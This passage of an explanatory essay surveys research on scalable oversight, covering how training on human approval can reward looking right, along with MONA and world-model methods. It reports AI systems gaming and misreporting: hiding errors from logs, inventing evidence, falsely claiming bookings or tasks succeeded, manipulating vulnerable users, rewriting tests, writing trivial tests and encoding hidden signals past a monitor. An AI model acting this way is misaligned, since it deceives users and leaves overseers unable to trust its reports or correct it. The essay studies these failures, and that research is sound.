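In the paper's notation, **B** is the table of the judge's beliefs, with a row for each thing she might see and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying **B** by a return function gives the values V that she puts on what she sees. The *kernel* of **B**, written ker **B**, is the set of return functions for which all these values are zero, such as the differences of −2, 8 and 0. Longer trajectories add a restriction, because a return is a sum of the rewards of the states along the way. **Γ** is the operation that turns rewards into returns, and its *image*, im **Γ**, is the set of return functions that some assignment of rewards can produce. Two return functions lead to the same choices exactly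 when, apart from a constant, their difference belongs to

ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**

which Lang and colleagues call the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, comparisons determine the return function up to a constant, as they do for a judge who sees everything.

The restriction on returns is enough to remove the ambiguity in the NumPy example. The judge can't tell whether the agent skipped NumPy or installed it silently, but she can recognise every other trajectory. The return from stopping after Python follows from three of these:

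Python then a failed NumPy installation − a failed NumPy installation alone + doing nothing

With that return known, her rating of the silent log reveals the value of a silent success.

In the CUDA example, the ambiguity remains. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent added the instruction to discard errors, so the comparisons reveal only an average of the returns in the two cases. A return function that gives a huge reward to success with the instruction, and correspondingly less to success without it, fits the feedback. An agent trained on it would hide errors even though the algorithm's model of the judge's beliefs was exactly right.

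Variation in the judge's beliefs can help identify her values. Suppose that on busy evenings she thinks only half of the clean-looking plates are clean underneath. She then rates such a plate at −0.5 if she holds the true values and at 2.5 if she holds the alternative values, so we can tell from her choices which she holds. Lang and colleagues describe a similar case in which two hidden states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time, so the delay changes what the judge believes.

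Random noise does less damage than missing facts. In another of their examples, the agent takes one of two actions, worth −1 and 2, and the judge's observation correctly indicates which one two-thirds of the time. If she initially thinks the two actions are equally likely, she values the two observations at 0 and 1. These values differ by 1 rather than the true 3, but an algorithm that knows the error rate can recover the true difference.

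### A small experiment

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on the CUDA and NumPy examples with a simulated judge. They fitted two reward models to the judge's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories, one in the ordinary way and one with her beliefs built in, and then computed the best policy for each. They set r to 1 and repeated every case ten times, with the same outcome each time.

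| Case | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF | With the judge's beliefs built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Install and show errors | Installs and hides errors | Installs and hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Stop after the drivers | Installs and shows errors | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Install with the default log | Skips NumPy | Installs with the default log |
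| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Install with the default log | Installs with the detailed log | Installs with the default log |

The ordinary method failed in all four cases, and the correction found the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes, the second CUDA case, to luck, because ambiguity remained there too and the algorithm happened to settle on a harmless return function. The theory therefore explains only the two successes in the NumPy example, where the ambiguity disappears.

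Taking the judge's beliefs into account can even lead to a worse result than ignoring them. The paper gives an example with three actions in which ordinary RLHF finds the best one, but some of the return functions that fit the feedback, given her beliefs, favour a worse one. A practical method would therefore need a cautious way to choose among return functions that fit the feedback equally well.

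The experiment shows that the correction can work when a researcher supplies the beliefs. It involved no human judges or language models, and the environment had seven states.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, the judge calculates an expected return from her beliefs and then chooses by the usual formula. Lang and colleagues accept that people don't do this, but they consider the assumption generous and expect real judges to cause problems at least as bad.

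They also show that in some environments no pattern of choices by the judge would lead training to the best policy. Suppose that at the sink, a thorough wash cleans both sides of a plate but breaks one plate in a hundred, while a quick rinse cleans only the top and breaks none. Even if the thorough wash is the best policy, the judge, looking from above, sees only a clean-looking plate or a broken one. If her choices favour clean-looking plates, training selects the rinse, because it produces them every time. If they favour broken plates, training selects smashing them.

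The judge in the model also doesn't know which policy produced the run in front of her. If she knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about the environment, the average rating of its runs would equal its true average return. She would know, for example, that CUDA has failed whenever the error-hiding agent leaves a log with only the drivers in it, and she would rate that log at −5. Hiding errors raises the agent's ratings because her suspicion does not match how the agent behaves. Real judges could adjust their suspicion, but only after somebody discovers a few hidden failures, and further training may change the agent's behaviour again.

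The correction also requires the table of beliefs, **B**, which has five rows and eight columns in the CUDA example. CAGE 2, the simulated network of 13 machines, allows up to 4.5 × 10¹⁵ different observations at a single step, and **B** needs a row for every possible sequence of them. The table would also differ between judges.

Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the beliefs assumed in **B** causes only a small error in the inferred returns. The size of the error in the returns depends on how clearly the judge's beliefs separate the possibilities.

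At the sink, the judge believes that 80 per cent of clean-looking plates are clean underneath on quiet evenings and 50 per cent on busy ones. If the algorithm assumes 55 per cent for busy evenings, and a broken plate again counts as −3, it infers values of 1.12 for a clean plate and −2.48 for a greasy one, close to the true 1 and −2. Now suppose she believes 75 per cent are clean on busy evenings and the algorithm assumes 81. It then infers −2.6 for a clean plate and 12.4 for a greasy one. This error of six percentage points reverses her inferred preference because her beliefs about the two kinds of evening are so similar.

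The model also assumes that what the judge sees depends only on the state of the environment, so it doesn't cover agents that describe their own results. Lang and colleagues give the example of a system that manages someone's money and falsely assures her that her assets are growing. Such an agent has more ways to mislead her than one that can only keep errors out of a log.

### Beliefs about features

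A person is also unlikely to assign probabilities to complete histories of an environment. An analyst who looks at a quiet log probably thinks something like "server 2 is fine", without any view on the other machines at each step. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about *features*, the general properties a person cares about.

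Their aim is to attribute a judge's approval to the behaviour she thinks she saw. In the 2017 experiments, judges approved of a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object. If the algorithm had been told that the judges believed the hand was holding the object, it could have inferred that they valued grasping and trained the hand to do that.

In this model, the true return is a weighted sum of the features that a trajectory really has, and the judge's rating is the same weighted sum over the features she believes it has:

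true return = Σ weight × true strength of the feature

judge's rating = Σ weight × believed strength of the feature

The algorithm is given both sets of strengths and has to infer the weights. For simplicity, the judge gives numerical ratings in the main theory, and an appendix covers comparisons.

In one example, a judge reviews four pieces of code for validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security vulnerabilities. One piece has a vulnerability, but she misses it. Since she never believes she is looking at a vulnerability, we can't infer from her ratings how much weight she gives to one. Her ratings would fit even a return function that rewards vulnerabilities.

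Lang and Forré then add a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that she does notice, which removes the ambiguity. Suppose she gives valid code a weight of 1 and a vulnerability a weight of −5. She rates the code with the missed vulnerability at 1 and the code with the noticed one at −4, and the algorithm infers the −5 from the difference. It can then correctly score the code with the missed vulnerability at −4, although she still thinks that code is fine. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the real features of every trajectory can be written as a weighted combination of the features she believed she saw in the examples.

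This could make human judgement more useful than it seems in the CUDA example. A judge would only have to catch enough vulnerabilities to show how much she minds them. But to apply the correction, the algorithm needs the information that the other piece of code contains a vulnerability and that she missed it.

Lang and Forré also show that the algorithm can use a broader model in place of the judge's exact belief model, as long as the broader model can represent every combination of true returns and ratings that the exact model can, and leaves no ambiguity. Broader models tend to leave more ambiguity, so it helps to know more about the judge.

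They illustrate this with a hand that presses a button on a two-by-two grid while the judge watches from below. She cannot tell whether the hand is directly above or directly below the button. If the algorithm can assign any reward to pressing from each position, a bonus for one can cancel a penalty for the other without affecting her ratings. If it assumes that she doesn't care which way up the scene is, the two rewards must be equal, which removes the ambiguity.

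For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a large AI model. Research has found that many human concepts correspond to simple weighted sums of this activity, so the model's features might cover the judge's. A second version of the model, prompted or further trained to think like a human judge, would represent her beliefs. They call this step the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiment on it. A model that imitates a person's answers may still represent the truth internally, so its activity would not reflect what she believes. They suggest starting with tasks where the relevant information is absent from the observations, so that a more capable model has no advantage over the judge. The same model could then process the full record to represent the truth and the judge's observations to represent her beliefs.

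The proposal is hardest to apply when the judge has all the facts but lacks the expertise to interpret them. The model then has to recognise what is true and predict which parts a person would miss. A developer with such a model could instead use it to point out the missed vulnerability and let the judge decide again. That would avoid modelling the judge's beliefs, but she would have to trust the model's output or be able to check it.

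## Evidence that training on approval can reward looking right

The theorem about judges with partial views describes an idealised judge, so it doesn't show whether training on real people's approval produces behaviour that only looks good. The 2017 experiments provide an early example of such behaviour. A simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object, and judges watched clips of its attempts. The hand moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Judges preferred these clips, and the policy learned to produce more of them.

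A flat picture contains few clues to depth. If the camera is 100 centimetres from the object and the hand stops 20 centimetres in front of it, the hand looks 100 / 80 = 1.25 times as large as it would if it touched the object. A judge who doesn't know how large the hand should look cannot use that difference to tell whether it is touching the object. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for judges to estimate depth.

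The reward in this example came from human choices, so it fits premise 4 (training favours behaviour that judges wrongly approve) better than the Road Runner agent that got past the Blocker does. But it is a single anecdote, with no count of how often the judges were wrong. The remedy also depended on the researchers noticing the trick, and tricks are much easier to notice in a simulated hand than in a long argument or a program.

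### Measuring approval and correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both whether people approved of a language model's output and whether it was correct, before and after training. They used two tasks where correctness could be checked. In one, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already established the right answer. In the other, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem (34 on average).

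Wen and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, to imitate good examples. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward that stood in for human approval. For question answering, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind, and the general one from ChatbotArena, a website where users say which of two models gave the better reply.

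For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they studied how their judges worked. The judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, those that the starting model's programs passed most often. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between two judges was 0.63. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the judges' verdicts, so the reward matched them more closely than correctness did.

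The people who later judged the results took no part in this training. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the question answering. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. An average passage has about 5,000 tokens, or 3,750 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so they had to search for the relevant lines. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and nobody judged the same question twice.

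The judges approved the trained models' outputs more often, although correctness hardly changed.

| | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

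The error rate covers all outputs, right and wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Of 1,000 wrong programs, judges would have accepted 296 before the model was trained and 479 afterwards. On the questions with two possible answers, after the model was trained on the task-specific reward, judges did worse than random guessing, which would be wrong half the time.

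Error rates rose for 71 and 76 per cent of judges in the two question-answering experiments and for 90 per cent in programming, so a few gullible judges could not explain the overall increase. The programming result is only just statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.049), which is unsurprising with ten judges. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not being lazier.

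Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness and repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. The increase in convincing errors therefore depended on the flawed reward, and reinforcement learning does not inevitably cause it.

### How wrong outputs became more convincing

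The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, but after training it looked real. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the judge accepted the answer because of them. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were also often inconsistent, which made them easy to detect. One argument switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent.

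The trained model's incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote, while the starting model's typically failed the first. One such program from the trained model passed only 26.8 per cent of the official tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but its structure was clear and the judge found the fault. The trained model wrote fewer separate functions and more tangled loops, so judges could not follow the logic and relied on their tests instead. It also made fewer of the obvious errors that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

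Wen and colleagues then tried to find the wrong programs automatically with a *probe*, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In earlier research, a probe had scored 99.3 per cent, where 50 is chance, at detecting faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it when a trigger appeared. On the model trained with the flawed reward, the probe did little better than chance.

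### Faults in the experiment

Wen and colleagues described their training as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this. They set out to build on the experiment, examined its code, and found faults that they believe account for much of the effect.

The most serious problem is that the question-answering reward models were given the question, the two answers and the model's argument during training, but not the passage. They could not check an argument against the passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right.

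The model in training was also missing most of each passage, because the code cut passages to fewer than 500 tokens, under a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 88.6 per cent of the shortened ones in the training set did not contain enough information to answer the question. In their own runs of the original code, the trained models gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time. If A and B are right equally often, a model that always answers B is right half the time and can improve only its argument.

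The programming experiment had a milder version of the fault. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

They corrected one experiment, question answering with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. The reward rose in both versions of the experiment, but accuracy went from about 52 to about 50 per cent in the original and from 49 to 72 per cent in the corrected one.

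To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues ran the new model and instructions with the passages withheld and shortened again. Accuracy stayed near chance, which shows how much the full text mattered. But the original pattern, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. In their summary, they attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text. This run does not support so strong a claim, because the change of model or instructions removed the pattern even with the text missing. They did not test which of the two was responsible, because each run needed eight large processors for about three days.

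They also did not repeat the study with human judges. The corrected model gives fewer wrong answers, but nobody has measured how convincing those are. Suppose the share of wrong answers that judges accept still rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent, as it did in the original. Before training, 51 per cent of answers would be wrong, and judges would accept 24 of every 100 answers in error. After training, 28 per cent would be wrong, and judges would accept 20 of every 100 in error. The model would be more useful overall, but its remaining errors would be harder to catch.

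Chandna and colleagues accept that, in theory, optimising for human feedback clearly rewards misleading people, and they say that this has happened in production systems trained on feedback from users. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training on paid judges' verdicts.

### Wen and colleagues' reply

In a response printed with the critique, Wen and colleagues say that they made the reward models flawed on purpose to simulate flawed supervision. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because people with little time cannot check every answer against a long text. They did not ask the models to deceive anyone, train them on examples of deception or reward it directly, and they still regard the deception of the human judges as unintended. They also say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, though the largest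 companies may have the resources to avoid it.

Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper never mentioned the withheld or shortened passages. They add that the earlier studies Wen and colleagues cite as precedent gave judges other help, such as a tool that checked whether a quotation came from the text.

Wen and colleagues have a point about hurried judges, who could not have read a whole passage in three minutes, but even a hurried judge can look up a quotation. The reward model did not have the passage, so the question-answering experiments show what happens when the reward contains almost no information about the truth. They are poor evidence about training in which the judge can check some of the facts.

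The programming experiment is stronger evidence. Its reward copied something the judges really did, which was to run a couple of easy tests, and its effect on people was large. But it used only ten judges and one small model, and its reward came from a rule that imitated human approval rather than from approval itself.

### Feedback from users

Some developers also train on ratings from the people who use their products. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering and more inclined to endorse users' doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which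 had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, the new version did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it anyway. Unlike a laboratory experiment, the case involves real people using a popular product. But it is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI did not publish a version of the model trained without the ratings. The users may also have understood the replies and simply enjoyed them. In that case, their approval was a poor guide to what was good for them, but they had not mistaken a wrong answer for a right one.

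Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the same incentive in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Carroll is also one of the three critics of Wen and colleagues' experiment. The team trained language models on ratings from simulated users in four settings: conversations resembling therapy, help with bookings, advice about personal decisions, and political questions. In the booking setting, the system sometimes returned an error, but users gave their rating before finding out whether the booking existed. The models learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded even when it had failed.

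In some runs, only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to recognise those users and manipulate them, while behaving properly with the rest. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a susceptible user. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows how a given pattern of approval affects training, but not how common that pattern is among real people.

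Other comparisons of models before and after training have conflicting results. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of replies with the top satisfaction rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. In its marketplace test, all four kinds of misleading language it tracked became more common. On political questions, vague qualifiers ("weasel words") rose by about 9.8 per cent and true but misleading statements by 4.1 per cent. By contrast, *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no consistent increase in faked answers after preference training in six public models, though it tested fake compliance with harmful requests, where a model has little approval to gain.

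### False claims of success

An impossible task is a convenient test of honesty because any claim to have completed it is false, so nobody needs to judge the work. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 made such a claim in 29 per cent of samples. GPT-5.4 did so in 7 per cent, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*.

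Other evaluations measure cheating, which is different from lying. A model that rewrites the tests so that its program passes has cheated even if it admits it, and a model can lie about a task without touching the tests. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates on impossible coding problems of 37.5 per cent for that model and 45 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Bowkis and colleagues give the same 45 per cent figure for Opus 4.7. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rates in *Section 4a* to 20 per cent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6.

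Rates of lying on impossible tasks are a poor guide to ordinary work, where most tasks are possible. If one task in a hundred were impossible and a model lied about 29 per cent of those, it would tell such lies on about three tasks in a thousand. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions with the new model and used an automatic monitor to classify the results. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4. For example, it more often treated existing work as its own. Nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. The monitor put 0.01 per cent of each model's results at its second-highest level of severity and none at the highest.

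The next generation did worse on a similar measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25 per cent of coding tasks taken from OpenAI's employees. OpenAI's examples include making up research results. In a test of whether models exceed their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards and its successor 0 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That test concerns the limits of an agent's authority, not its honesty, but it suggests that developers can change such behaviour considerably from one model to the next once they measure it.

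These figures show that recent models sometimes report success falsely, but not that human approval taught them to. A person who cannot check the work may prefer a confident report to an admission of failure, and training would then reinforce confident reports. But an automatic check with a loophole, or an AI judge that reads only the final message, would also reward a model for appearing to finish. A model could also copy overconfident reports from its training text. OpenAI names "overeagerness to complete the task" as one cause of GPT-5.6's behaviour, but this describes the tendency without identifying the reward behind it. To isolate the effect of human approval, a developer would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and compare them, as Wen and colleagues did on a small scale when they trained on true correctness.

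### How strong is the evidence for premise 4?

As a claim about mathematical models, premise 4 is proven for some judges who see only part of what happened.

In actual training, approval has rewarded looking right in at least some settings. The simulated hand is a clear but simple case with human judges. The programming experiment is the best measurement of the effect on people, and even its critics doubt that its faults explain most of the result. The withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests that approval can mislead a developer with far more resources than a university laboratory, at least when it comes from users.

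The size of the effect in present training is unknown. Developers now combine human verdicts with AI judges and automatic checks, and the published system cards do not separate the influence of each. The effect could also grow or shrink as models improve. The corrected question-answering experiment suggests that a model able to find the right answer may get approval by giving it, and so have less to gain from persuasion. On tasks that the model cannot do, or where the judge would reject a correct answer, persuasion still helps it get approval, and a more capable model can be better at persuading.

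## Judging results, steps or plans in place of actions

When people cannot tell good actions from bad ones, developers can measure what the actions achieve. They don't need to understand every decision of an agent defending a network if the network keeps running, or follow each robot in a factory if the goods come out on time. This works for many tasks, and developers rely on it heavily.

### Training on automatic checks

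In this kind of training, a program replaces the judge. It may run tests on code, check a formal proof line by line, compare a number with the known answer, or read the score from a simulator. The model makes several attempts at each task, the program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

Suppose a model writes eight programs for one problem and two of them pass all the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.25. A common method credits each attempt with its score minus the average, so each pass gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt gets 0 and the model learns nothing, so developers need tasks that the model can sometimes do.

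A program can easily run such a check millions of times, and a confident tone does not affect the result. It can also confirm a proof that no person could have found, so the model's skill is not limited by that of a demonstrator or judge. For these reasons, much of the training of capable agents now relies on automatic checks.

### When results are enough

People can judge an agent's results instead of its actions if the measure of results covers what matters, the agent cannot alter it, it is available soon enough, and people can undo a failure. Network outages and factory jams meet these conditions to different degrees.

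Outages are easy to measure, but an agent rewarded only for avoiding them has a reason to leave an infected server running, since taking it offline for cleaning counts as an outage. In the factory, the count of finished orders falls soon after a jam, but it doesn't account for how long each order takes. If a quick order takes one minute and a slow one five, the robots can finish 60 quick orders in an hour or 12 slow ones. An agent rewarded for the number of finished orders will put off the slow ones for as long as it can.

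A defensive agent needs permission to restart machines and change their settings. If that permission extends to the server that records outages, the agent can get a perfect score by stopping the recording. Similarly, a robot could carry the same crate past a counter twice to inflate its count. The developer can guard against both problems by measuring results somewhere the agent cannot reach, for example by having customers confirm their deliveries.

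Users notice an outage within seconds, and a jam slows production within minutes. An agent that takes one action a second has taken a few hundred by then, and a simulator may show which of them caused the problem. If an intruder waits 90 days before shutting a network down, there are about 7.8 million actions to search.

Staff can usually restart a server or clear a jam by hand, but whether that undoes the harm depends on the setting. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of AI agents by the likely consequences of failure. It classes code deployment as high risk but recoverable, and healthcare and critical infrastructure as critical because the harm is irreversible. An outage that stops an online shop's sales for an hour could kill a patient in a hospital, and clearing a jam does not undo the injury if a robot has crushed someone.

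Training in a simulator makes every failure reversible, because the developer can reset the simulator. But the quality of the results is limited by how closely the simulator matches the real network or factory.

Factory jams come close to meeting all four conditions, at least where the robots work away from people. Outages do too if keeping the service running is the whole task. Defending a network against intruders does not, because a stolen file may cause no outage, defenders may not discover the theft for months, and nobody can take the file back.

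### Supervising steps

A result can also be right for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model is asked how many crates 12 robots move in an hour if four are out of service and each of the others moves 30. The answer is 8 × 30 = 240. If the model writes 12 − 4 = 6 and then 6 × 40 = 240, its two mistakes cancel out, so checking only the answer would miss them, but a judge who reads each line would reject the first one.

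Judging each line of a solution is called *process supervision*, and judging only the answer is called *outcome supervision*. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues proposed step-level feedback to encourage good reasoning, and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) cites the second study as showing that process supervision can outperform outcome supervision alone in mathematical reasoning. One advantage of process supervision is that it locates the error, whereas a wrong answer at the end of a 20-line solution could come from any of the lines. However, someone has to make 20 judgements instead of one, and has to be able to follow every line.

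Later researchers generated the step scores automatically from what happens after each step. This saves labour, but it makes the scores depend on results again.

Steps that each score well can still produce a bad result. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a programming task. A language model first wrote ten tests for a problem, and a second model scored them for correctness. The first model then wrote a program and received a reward for each of its own tests that the program passed. After about 500 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, when asked for a program that sorts a list, the model wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test.

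Each test was correct, so the scorer had no reason to mark it down. The trick needed both steps, and ordinary training reinforced the trivial tests because they led to an easy reward later. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it, and this may have affected which tricks it found.

### Rewarding foresight

Farquhar and colleagues' remedy, MONA, is short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

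reward now + all later rewards

whereas MONA chooses it to maximise

reward now + approval

The approval is a judge's estimate, made without seeing what follows, of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the judge. In the programming task, the agent no longer got credit for writing trivial tests that made the program's reward easy to earn. The agent trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests than the ordinary agent did, but its programs did better on tests that the researchers had kept back.

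The paper's simplest environment is a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera that watches the hole. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step, with a limit of 50 steps. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in.

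Suppose pushing in one box takes 6 steps and the trick takes 20. Pushing in one box earns a reward of 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the trick earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so ordinary training selects the trick.

For MONA, the researchers computed the approval from a policy that pushes in one box as intended. Under that policy, a position k steps from the end is worth 1 − 0.01k. A first step towards the hole leaves five more steps, so the agent receives −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94. A first step towards blocking the camera leaves seven, so it receives −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92. The agent therefore heads for the hole, and the second box does not affect the comparison. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that always used the trick at the start, and it stopped doing so after training with MONA.

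The margin is only 0.02, so if each approval carried a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the approvals would rank these two steps the wrong way round about 44 per cent of the time. When the researchers added such noise, the agent could finish the task reliably only if it took account of rewards several steps ahead. The trick returned when the agent looked too far ahead, but even with a lot of noise, some intermediate distance gave good performance without the trick.

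MONA works only if the approval does not depend on what happens next. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based on the summaries. In the invented data, cash flow pointed to the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality always did. The rewarded decision earned 1 and the other earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The agent trained without MONA beat 0.4 by encoding nationality in the tone of its summaries, which were harsher for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The agent trained with MONA stayed at about 0.4. But when the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the agent trained with MONA developed the same hidden signal.

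An agent trained with MONA cannot learn a good strategy if the judge doesn't see in advance that it is good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that expert players at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. A judge scoring that move before seeing its results would have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval correctly measures how well an expert would do from the next position, MONA's policy is at least as good as the expert's. An agent trained in the ordinary way will usually collect more reward than either. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, because developers could probably still detect and correct the tricks those systems learned.

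MONA also does not prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that lists the expected answer to each test. Another weakness is that MONA relies more on the judge's foresight, which is poor in the cases that matter most here. If an analyst sees no point in a precaution, the agent will learn to skip it, and training will not correct for her mistake if an intrusion follows.

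### Judging predicted behaviour

A judge may have better foresight if she can watch a simulation of what an agent would do before it acts. ReQueST, a method Reddy and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains a predictor on recordings of an environment, uses it to generate imaginary behaviour, and asks a person to label that behaviour. A reward model trained on the labels can mark a crash as bad even if the agent has never crashed.

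Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, developed the idea further, using a car-racing game in place of the real world. They trained a predictor on 600 recorded games. A person then drove inside the predictor for about five minutes, visiting dangerous situations on purpose, and compared 500 pairs of clips from those drives. For each pair, the person first said whether each clip was safe. The algorithm treated the preference for a clip as certain if it was the only safe one, but gave the preferred clip a probability of only 0.75 if both were safe, so that safety counted for more than speed.

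On the real track, the agent used the predictor to try out many random sequences of actions and the reward model to score them. It carried out the first few actions of the best sequence and then planned again.

The comparisons took 66 minutes. ReQueST's best model needed about 102 minutes of labelling, and the person also waited four hours for the computer to generate clips. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the real track drove on the grass for about 50,000 steps while learning, which the new method avoided entirely. Adding questions about safety kept the car on the road more than asking about preferences alone, though the car covered less track.

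If the predictor makes errors, the judge may approve a clip of something that would not happen, or never see a danger that the predictor left out. Small errors also build up over a clip. If the predictor has a 99 per cent chance of keeping an obstacle in the picture at each step, the obstacle will still be there after 50 steps only 61 per cent of the time.

The agent then plans with the same predictor. Because it picks the sequence that looks best, it tends to choose plans that look good only because the predictor is wrong about them. If one sequence in a thousand wrongly looks excellent, a search through a thousand sequences has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of these errors.

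In the racing game, the method worked even with a fairly poor predictor. With only 25 recorded games, the predictor could barely draw a bend, but the car drove only a little worse. With ten games, the car could hardly drive at all. It also drove much worse when the researchers changed the colours of both the road and the grass, though it could still drive when they changed only one. Kazantzidis and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong answers from the judge. Random answers to 60 per cent of the pairs in which both clips were safe did limited damage, but the method failed once more than about 15 per cent of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

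A racing track is much easier to predict than an intruder who changes tactics. A predictor must also be trained on recordings that include something like the danger. If it were trained on recordings of a factory that never jams, its predictions would not show a jam.

Showing the judge predicted results also weakens the protection that MONA offers. Farquhar and colleagues note that approval based on a perfect simulation of the agent's future behaviour would create much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. With an imperfect simulator, the agent at least gains nothing from exploiting features of the world that the simulator lacks. A developer who gives the judge more information about consequences therefore also gives the agent more reason to stage them.

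### Calibrating an agent's caution

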